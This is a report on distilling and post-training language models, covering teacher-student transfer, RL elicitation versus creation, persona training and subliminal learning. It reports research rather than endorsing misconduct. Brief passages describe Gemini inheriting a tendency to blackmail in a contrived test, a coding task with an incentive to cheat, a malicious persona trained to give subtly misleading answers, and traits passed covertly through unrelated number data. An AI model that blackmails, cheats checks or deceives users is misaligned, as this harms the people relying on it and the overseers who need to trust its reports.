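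Summaries can still help a great deal. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained students on a teacher's actions in long tasks while leaving the space for reasoning empty. In some runs they added a short summary of the teacher's reasoning after the empty space. To keep the student from losing its own way of thinking, they also penalised it for drifting from its earlier probabilities on text that it had written itself. These are the success rates on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out errands across simulated everyday apps:

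| Student | Teacher | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and summaries | 7% | 48% |

The small student trained with summaries outperformed a student eight times its size trained on actions alone, so the choice of data mattered more here than the size of the student. Unexpectedly, the actions-only students could reason again when the researchers allowed it, and they did so in their own style while still acting like the teacher. A strong agent's actions are evidently useful training data even without the reasoning behind them.

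RL after distillation can make up for some faults in the distillation data. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on a teacher's exact traces with one trained on approximate versions of them. The student trained on exact traces was ahead straight after distillation. After RL on maths problems, the two students performed essentially the same on two hard maths benchmarks, and both did better than a student trained with RL alone.

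In another experiment, Javaheri and colleagues deliberately degraded the teacher's outputs. After RL, students whose teachers had lost 10% or 30% of their performance almost caught up with a student of the original teacher, but a student whose teacher had lost 86% stayed behind.

Their explanation is that distillation gives a student some chance of solving problems it used to fail, and RL then makes those occasional successes regular. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* similarly describes RL as better for single attempts and distillation as better for widening the range of problems a student can solve over many attempts. Approximate traces only need to be good enough to produce a few successes that RL can reinforce.

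This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, since OpenAI's students also had some RL and those trained on exact traces still did better. But OpenAI's RL was light, and the tasks were coding and security, where a long run gives a student more chances to go wrong. Javaheri and colleagues ran RL only on models of up to 3 billion parameters and only in maths. Their comparison of exact and approximate traces also focuses on the two harder benchmarks and leaves out GSM8K, where students trained on approximate traces sometimes lost more of their earlier ability. Nobody has published a test of whether a full RL run would remove the advantage OpenAI found.

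At this small scale, distilling first made the RL more successful. Microsoft AI's engineers have doubts about long RL runs after distillation, and they could also be right, because their runs are much longer.

A student's score immediately after SFT can understate what it gained from its teacher. To test a score gap fairly, researchers would also give the student some RL, then compare it with a copy that had the same RL but no training on the teacher's outputs.

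### Feedback on the student's own attempts

All of these methods train the student only on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues from its own text, and once it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation its training didn't cover. Each further step can take it further from the text it was trained on.

On-policy distillation deals with this by changing who writes. The student attempts the problem, and the teacher reads the attempt and gives its own probability for every token that the student chose. Each token then gets a penalty:

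penalty = log p_student(token | student's text so far) − log p_teacher(token | student's text so far)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If both give it 0.9, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own attempts is called the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher, and training reduces it. Thinking Machines compares this to a chess coach who grades each of the student's own moves from blunder to brilliant.

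This loss differs from the SFT loss mainly in that the student wrote the text before each token. The student therefore also learns how the teacher would continue after the student's mistakes, which never appear in the teacher-written text used for SFT.

Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because the ice melts, but a small Qwen student model did plain arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The large teacher model penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning most heavily, and hardly penalised the final answer, which was predictable from what the student had already written. Ordinary RL would have given the whole attempt a single failing score.

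The Qwen team's own figures, which Thinking Machines quotes, compare the methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. RL and on-policy distillation both started from a model that had already trained on a teacher's answers:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
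| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own run, Thinking Machines took the student that had reached 60% on AIME'24 after 400,000 prompts and raised it to 70% with about 77,000 more. It estimated that ordinary SFT would need 2 million prompts to reach the same score. Compared with that, its method used about 9 times less computation if the SFT data already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate it. Both ratios depend on the 2-million estimate and leave out the computation needed to train the teacher.

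Thinking Machines ended up using Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-8B is the post-trained version of the base model that the student started from, so the two had the same pretraining and the gap the student closed came from post-training. The result shows that teacher feedback can copy post-training with little compute, but it can't show that a student could catch up with a teacher whose pretraining was better.

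On-policy distillation only scores what the student writes, so it can't teach a fact that the student never mentions. Thinking Machines gives the example of a company's internal documents. A student that has never seen them assigns the right words a probability near zero. SFT can raise that probability because it trains the student to predict the teacher's words, so engineers usually begin with SFT and turn to on-policy distillation later. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but a customer who sees only a closed model's answers can't compute them.

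RL can build on distillation, as it can on training with traces. In *OPDSearch+*, Wang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, first using an ordinary instruction-following model's feedback on the student's own searches and then using RL. The final model beat earlier RL-trained models of the same size on seven benchmarks, by 13.1% on one that requires facts from several documents. Distillation alone would have limited the student to the teacher's level, according to Wang, and RL alone settled on a worse solution.

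### How far a day's post-training can take a small model

*PostTrainBench* gives an AI agent a base model, a target benchmark and 10 hours on a single H100 processor, then compares the result with the base model maker's own tuned version. The agents find or write their own training data and choose their own methods. The rules, as listed in Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, forbid training on the test questions, altering the marking or swapping in another model. The first version covered seven benchmarks and four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the makers' versions.

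Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one of the four, Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned by GPT-5.6 Sol | Tuned by Claude Opus 4.8 | Tuned by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calling) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 4.9 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
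| Arena-Hard (open-ended chat) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

On the weighted average, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 79% of the gap between the base model and Qwen's own version ((36.5 − 4.5) / (44.8 − 4.5)), and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 65%. Every version in the table started from the same base, so the whole gap came from post-training, and a short run on one processor closed most of it.

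Much of that recovery may come from learning the answer format. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The base model scored 4.9%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. A model that learned only to name one of the four options would gain 20 points and appear to close 71% of the gap to Qwen's version without knowing any more science. Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench*, a company's commentary on the first results, says more generally that simple SFT on instructions and formats closes a large part of the gap quickly and that the rest is much harder to close. A tester could measure the effect of format by giving the base model a few worked examples in its prompt.

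The comparison also favours the agents because they trained a separate model for each benchmark, while Qwen's version has to handle everything. This helps explain how agents can beat a model's makers on narrow tasks. Maxim AI reports that in the first round, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calling, against 67% for Google's version. On open-ended chat, which has no single format to learn, even the better of the two agents in the table stayed 12 points behind Qwen's version.

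Distillation is common in the industry, so the makers' versions don't reliably show what a company can do without a teacher model. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. A newer model can therefore beat an older one partly because its developer had access to better teachers.

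One such claim is that Claude Opus 4.8 improved through distillation from stronger models. That would not be surprising, since the practice is common, but only Anthropic's own account of the training could confirm it. Without that account, the claim is a guess and can't explain any particular share of the model's improvement.

### Finding out whether the student only sounds like its teacher

The crowd workers of 2023 went wrong because they judged how answers looked. Better tests look at places where copied manner doesn't help.

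The simplest check is to test the student outside the area it was trained on. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a student that used to answer in Thai when asked for Lao. After training on the larger model's translations, it reached 93% of the teacher's score in Lao, and its Thai remained intact. The Thai result shows that learning Lao did not damage a related skill. A different test, such as translation into another language the student handles badly, would be needed to show whether it had become a better translator in general. The 93% compares the student's final score with the teacher's, so the share of the gap it closed depends on where it started. It would have closed 65% of the gap if it had started at 80% of the teacher's score, and 92% if it had started at 10%.

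Factual recall tends to reveal a weaker base model. Mitchell and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge depends heavily on pretraining, so a small student that has caught up in maths should still lag on obscure facts missing from its distillation data. The tester should first check that both models can use the answer format. Otherwise, a gain like the one on Natural Questions could be mistaken for new knowledge.

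A small difference in accuracy per step can become a large difference in success on long tasks. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its student 98% of the time, and that any wrong step ruins the run. The teacher would complete 95% of 10-step tasks and the student 82%, but on 100-step tasks those rates would fall to 61% and 13%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a student that copied its teacher's moves without learning to recover will behave more like this simple model. Plotting both models' success against task length shows whether the gap widens. Gains from distillation can carry over to long tasks to some extent. The small student that Kopiczko and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified.

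The test problems should also be new to both models. The AIME'24 problems have been public since early 2024, so later models' pretraining data may include them. A teacher that has memorised a solution can also pass it on in its traces, which would make the student seem to have learned to solve the problem. Using problems written after both models finished training avoids this. Each answer in a 30-problem set is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a tester needs several sets or many attempts.

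Even a student that passes all these tests may not have needed a stronger teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American open model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve its financial reasoning. As a control, they trained a copy on the student's own outputs, and the copy reached the same score. They work for CTGT, a company that sells models of this kind, and they tested only financial reasoning. But their control is easy to run, and few distillation studies include it. If a student gains as much from its own outputs as from a stronger model's, the training brought out something it could already do, and the gain did not depend on the teacher's greater ability.

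## Copying a stronger model's character and habits

Developers can copy either a model's manner or its ability without the other. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on the same gentle, loving character. Before and after training, they repeatedly let each model choose which of two traits to adopt, such as pedantic or supportive, and ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. Training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. It changed their scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, by no more than about 2 points, to 65%, 74% and 59%, so the models still differed by up to 15 points.

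Style misled the crowd workers of 2023, but it is also easy to miss learning that doesn't change a model's style. Kopiczko and colleagues' student models still reasoned in their own way, so a tester who looked only at style would have missed what the models had learned.

### Traits that Gemini takes from fine-tuning

Many of a model's habits come from the example answers in its SFT data. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a coding task with an incentive to cheat. RL therefore seems to have added little to these habits, although the company doesn't claim this holds for other model families.

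Removing example answers that show a bad habit often works poorly as a way to stop a model from learning it, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The paper investigates three traits of Gemini. One is negative emotion, which the researchers rated from 0 to 10 while a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong. Another is date confusion, in which a model asked to summarise a document from 2026 doubts that it is really 2026. The third is blackmail, in a highly contrived test that gives the model an opportunity to commit it.

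To trace these traits, the researchers needed a model without them, so they chose Olmo 3. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, along with the answers Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They then collected new answers to the same prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set of answers.

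Date confusion and blackmail persisted only when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion fell whichever model wrote the answers, which suggests this emotion depended on something in Gemini's own SFT data that Olmo's prompts did not bring out.

The researchers next looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. Both traits followed the same pattern:

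| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |

Dropping the date prompts still left more than 9,000 answers from Gemini and no examples of another way to treat dates, so the trained model apparently treated them in a way that fitted the rest of the data. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts instead gave it examples of a different behaviour. Google DeepMind isn't sure whether the model inferred a whole character from the remaining answers or learned from milder instances of the trait that the selection had missed. It took especially few of Gemini's answers to make blackmail more common. Using them for 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data, was enough.

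Olmo is an imperfect comparison for blackmail because it almost never identified the opportunity, so its low blackmail rate may reflect a lack of ability. Comparing teachers is more reliable because Gemini 3 Flash was always the student. When trained on Olmo's answers, Gemini identified the opportunity slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to blackmail once it had identified it.

### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

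The teacher in CTGT's study of financial reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash, refuses or softens its answers to many questions that are sensitive in China. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the student, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had become censored, and found that it had not.

They wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere. For example, they paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. A model that avoids all grim subjects would do equally badly on both, while one that protects China would do worse only on the first. Four models from different American companies scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the 76 pairs on core political topics:

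| Model | Chinese topic | Matched topic | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student became better at finance without becoming more censored. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it builds distilled models for financial firms. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that such firms have hesitated to use models derived from Chinese ones, but also that the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese models. CTGT has released its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

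The finance result needs more caution. CTGT advertises a score of 83.6% for its self-taught version, against 81.9% for the much larger Kimi K3. Both models were limited to 8,000 tokens per answer, and Kimi K3 finished only about 91% of the problems within that limit. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, Kimi K3 scored 89.9%, according to a forum post by CTGT's chief executive, cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

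Several people replied to the post saying the result was obvious because the training data contained nothing about China. CTGT answered that it had set out to test whether censorship would transfer through unrelated data.

### Why some traits carried over and censorship did not

The difference most likely comes from the range of the training data. Google DeepMind's students learned from 10,000 general prompts, many involving dates, role-play or refusals, while CTGT's student learned only from finance data. CTGT's student also had little chance to pick up the teacher's general character, because it learned from only about 100 tokens of corrected reasoning after each mistake.

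Experiments on an earlier DeepSeek model support this explanation. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors but other companies' models answer. They put them to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and none censored more than 0.3% of them. The researchers then distilled a Qwen model themselves with 1,000 reasoning examples, and in some runs added censored answers about Taiwan:

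| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0% | 33.8% |
| 1,000 reasoning examples | 84.6% | 41.9% |
| The same, plus 30 censored answers | 81.2% | 43.4% |

With the 30 extra answers, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It still scored well above the original model on both benchmarks. Evidently, a student can gain the same skill with or without the teacher's censorship, depending on about 3% of the training data.

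This doesn't fully explain why date confusion survived when the researchers dropped every prompt that mentioned a date. R1's censorship may be easier to filter out because it is so distinct. Its censored answers skip the written reasoning and usually repeat a stock passage, so its ordinary answers may carry little trace of the censorship. By contrast, doubt about dates could show faintly in many kinds of answer.

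A better test would train an American base model on DeepSeek's answers to thousands of general questions, with everything about China removed. If censorship still appeared, CTGT's reassuring result would apply only to narrow training.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher model's traits can pass to a student through data unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Owls* that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, and failed when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

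The usual explanation is that the effect depends on initialisation, the random weights that a network has before pretraining. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, the teacher's preference for owls is a small change to weights that the student also has. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. The same numbers have no particular connection to owls in a network with different weights.

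*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's instruction works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns nearly the same vector from the numbers. Other models represent owls in a different direction, so this vector would not stand for owls in them.

A shared initialisation helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this test, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different initialisations and were pretrained on their data in a different order, 19% met it, with a typical gain of under 1 point.

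The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. In the best case, the student named wolves in 98% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model named them in 9%. They report that the effect vanishes when training changes all the weights, though Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a much smaller model.

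Subliminal learning can transmit skills as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, while the best system prompt they tried reached 30%. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers did not improve.

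CTGT's teacher and student came from different base models, so subliminal learning would have been weak at best. The study therefore gives little reassurance about a Chinese teacher paired with a student built on a Chinese base model, which CTGT plans to test next. Two traits passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but Google DeepMind thinks subliminal learning was probably not the cause, because these models also have different initialisations.

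### How well a persona holds under pressure

A developer can give a model a persona through a system prompt, a steering vector or training. Maiya and colleagues compared all three, using eleven personas that ranged from poetic to malicious. For the trained versions, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing each character. They had a larger model answer in character, then trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then generated 12,000 reflections and conversations in character, and they trained it on those too.

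To test whether the personas would persist under pressure, the researchers added instructions such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from the answer. Personas set by a system prompt often reverted to the standard helpful assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas held up best on average.

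They also started conversations with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue from there. The classifier's score, which has a maximum of 1, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for versions trained without the reflections and conversations.

Trained personas also gave more coherent answers. This is how often a judge model preferred them on coherence:

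| Trained persona against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and other language models judged their outputs. The tests were also short. The best comparison on long tests comes from *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic meetings. In one set of simulations, a measure of how well each turn matched its speaker shifted by 0.38 to 0.45 between early and late turns with prompts alone, and by at most 0.13 after fine-tuning.

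Training also worked better than prompting for emotional stability. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) repeatedly told models that their answers to puzzles were wrong. Even with reassuring words in every prompt, 10.5% of Gemma's responses showed strong frustration. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers cut the rate across all the paper's tests from 35% to 0.3% with no reassurance in the prompts. It did not lower maths or reasoning scores.

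Character can still affect a score. Maiya and colleagues' malicious version of Llama fell from 67% to 54% on MMLU, but its training had encouraged it to give subtly misleading answers, so many of its errors may not reflect missing knowledge.

### Testing habits and ability separately

To compare two models' habits, a tester can choose behaviours that matter for the work, such as asking for help, admitting doubt or claiming to have finished, and count them across several hundred varied prompts. With 400 prompts per model and a behaviour that appears in about 10% of answers, a difference smaller than roughly 4 percentage points could plausibly be chance. Matched questions like CTGT's help to separate a specific habit from a general one. Changing the system prompt shows whether a habit depends on that prompt.

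Some of the conversations should be long and difficult. In Soligo and colleagues' longest test, Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 out of 10 on the first turn to 5.5 by the eighth. A single-turn comparison would have made it look almost as calm as the other models.

The tester should score ability on new tasks with a checker that ignores style, such as unit tests for code. To find out whether character explains part of a score gap, the tester can train one copy of the weaker model on conversations that show the stronger model's character but contain no solutions to similar tasks. A second copy should get the same amount of training on the weaker model's own ordinary answers. If the first copy's score rises from 40 to 46 and the second's from 40 to 41, the new character accounts for about 5 points of the gain. If the stronger and weaker models come from the same base, a third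 model should write the conversations in the stronger model's character, because the stronger model's own text might also pass on skills.

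## Telling abilities brought out by training from abilities created by it

A higher score after training doesn't by itself show whether the training made an existing ability reliable (elicitation) or created a new one (capability creation). The difference matters for predicting how capable a weaker model could become. If RL only elicits abilities, a developer can estimate the best possible result in advance by sampling the base model many times, but that estimate will be too low if RL also creates them.

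### What a model can reach within a budget

Language models give almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so in principle a base model can already write any program or proof. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define a model's abilities as the behaviours it can produce within a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They call this set the model's accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviours already in the set more likely, and creation adds new ones.

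Whether training created an ability or elicited it depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose an agent fixes a certain kind of bug once in 500 attempts. It has about a 2% chance of fixing the bug within 10 attempts and about a 98% chance within 2,000. If training makes the fix routine, a tester who allows 10 attempts would count the gain as creation, while one who allows 2,000 would count it as elicitation. A claim that training created an ability therefore means little unless it gives the number of attempts.

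Li and Liu describe four regimes:

| Regime | What the base model does before training | What could produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour regularly | Examples or preferences that make it consistent |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Almost never gets to the end, because the task needs a run of unlikely steps | Search, rewards for useful steps along the way, tools, or feedback from an environment |
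| Unsupported | Never produces it | New information, such as further pretraining |

Tail reweighting is easy to mistake for the creation of a new ability, because a score can rise sharply when rare successes become common. Li and Liu offer the regimes to help diagnose gains, but don't give exact boundaries between them.

Knowing the type of training isn't enough to tell whether it created an ability or brought it out. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can give a student abilities it lacked, while SFT on answers the student already gives can only make those answers more consistent. RL that stays close to the base model mostly brings out abilities the model already has. RL combined with search or tools may create new ones, but Li and Liu would then credit the whole system rather than the reward alone.

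### How far a reward can raise a rare answer

RL often includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The training looks for the distribution of answers q that maximises

average reward − β × KL(q, p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution of answers, KL measures how far q has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q has a simple form:

q(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(R / β) / Z

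This kind of training multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the reward for the answer, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability from low-reward answers to high-reward ones.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is correct 1% of the time. Its odds of being correct are 1 to 99, and RL multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is about 22,000, so the odds become roughly 222 to 1, or 99.6%. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is only 7.4, and the model is correct about 7% of the time. The same calculation for rarer answers gives:

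| Base model's chance of a correct answer | After RL, β = 0.5 | After RL, β = 0.2 | After RL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A modest change in β can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails a problem into one that nearly always solves it. The formula only rescales what was already there, though someone who saw only the scores would probably think the model had learned something new.

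The formula describes an ideal result, and RL can approach it only for answers that appear during training. Microsoft AI's recipe uses groups of 128 attempts. A correct answer with a 1% chance per attempt appears in 72% of these groups, but one with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one group in 7,800, so training might never reward it. Some recent recipes drop the penalty, which removes the limit set by β, but the model still learns only from its own attempts.

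### Sampling the base model many times

If RL only makes existing successes more common, the base model should catch up with its RL-trained version when both get enough attempts. Researchers test this by comparing the two models' pass@k scores as k grows.

Suppose a base model can solve 80% of the problems in a benchmark, but succeeds on each of those in only 5% of attempts. After training, it can solve 60% of the problems and succeeds on each of those in 90% of attempts.

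| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 30 | 63% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 28 attempts. In this example, training made the model reliable on most of the problems it could already solve sometimes, but left it unable to solve the rest of them.

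Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions, which were ahead at one attempt, when both were given many attempts at maths, programming and questions about images. In maths, they compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained directly with RL, and the base models moved ahead somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a science and maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

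They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as the training went on:

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the single-attempt score and barely lowered the score at 256 attempts. Most of the later loss at 256 attempts came while the model was fitting its training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. A larger training set might have reduced the loss.

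Individual problems followed the same pattern. On AIME'24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the RL version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL version solved 20, including one that the base model never solved. Yue and colleagues also tried six RL algorithms and got similar results. They conclude that current RL methods don't take a model beyond what its base model could already do, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can.

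### Lucky guesses and the value of reliability

At large k, some of the base model's successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME'24. A program that guessed at random that many times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

They checked for this by reading the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 school maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. For AIME'24, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without working. On the hardest of those left, 5 of 6 clear cases had sound reasoning. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

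Another weakness is that the base models already scored very high when given many attempts. Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.2% on MATH500 with 256 attempts, which left less than 4 points for any newly created ability to add. Yuan and colleagues, whose own experiments suggest the opposite, argue that the negative results hold only for tasks like these.

Reliability also matters a great deal to users, who usually get only one answer. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to judge its usefulness.

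Because errors compound over a long task, making each step more reliable can make a longer task feasible. A model that gets each step right 5% of the time will finish a ten-step job about once in ten trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish it in 35% of attempts. Training that only elicited each step would therefore have created the ability to do the whole job in any practical number of attempts. Pass@k curves for short maths problems can't show this kind of gain, which matters most for agents.

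### Starting reinforcement learning earlier

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to SFT, not RL. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL. The problems were GSM8K-style school maths.

RL worked surprisingly early, raising pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% in a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, although the RL-only copy had never been shown a worked solution. RL alone also raised pass@32, so the model solved problems that the base copy had failed in 32 attempts. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly, as in the earlier work.

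Their explanation is that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so there is little left to find during RL, which mostly concentrates the model's outputs on what it has seen. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in maths and still found that the base models caught up with the RL-trained ones. Perhaps the Qwen base models' pretraining data included many worked solutions, which would have had much the same effect as SFT.

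The experiments also differed in how many attempts they allowed. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and many of the crossings in the earlier study occurred after more attempts than that. A model that seems to solve new problems within 32 attempts may only have become more likely to solve problems it used to solve once in 200 attempts. In Li and Liu's terms, that gain would count as creation with 32 attempts and elicitation with 1,000.

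Early RL was also fragile. Some runs on copies trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens never improved, and the reported gains exclude them. On harder competition maths, direct RL did worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining fixed that. Making the model four times larger raised its starting score but didn't increase the gain from RL. Across all the copies, the base model's pass@k predicted its performance after RL. That supports a moderate version of the elicitation view, in which RL can extend what a model can do, but which abilities it can add depends on pretraining.

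### Learning to combine known skills

Real maths problems are poor evidence that training created an ability, because nobody knows exactly what a model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that change a string of letters. They first taught a model each function separately by ordinary next-token training, then used RL on problems that required applying one function to the result of another.

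The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. This skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither next-token training on the same data nor RL on single functions produced these abilities. According to Yuan and colleagues, a model trained with RL on single functions became excellent at each function but still failed to combine them.

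Later experiments also found that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised models above 69% on individual maths skills, but they almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. They also scored close to zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills doesn't reliably improve performance on the combined tasks.

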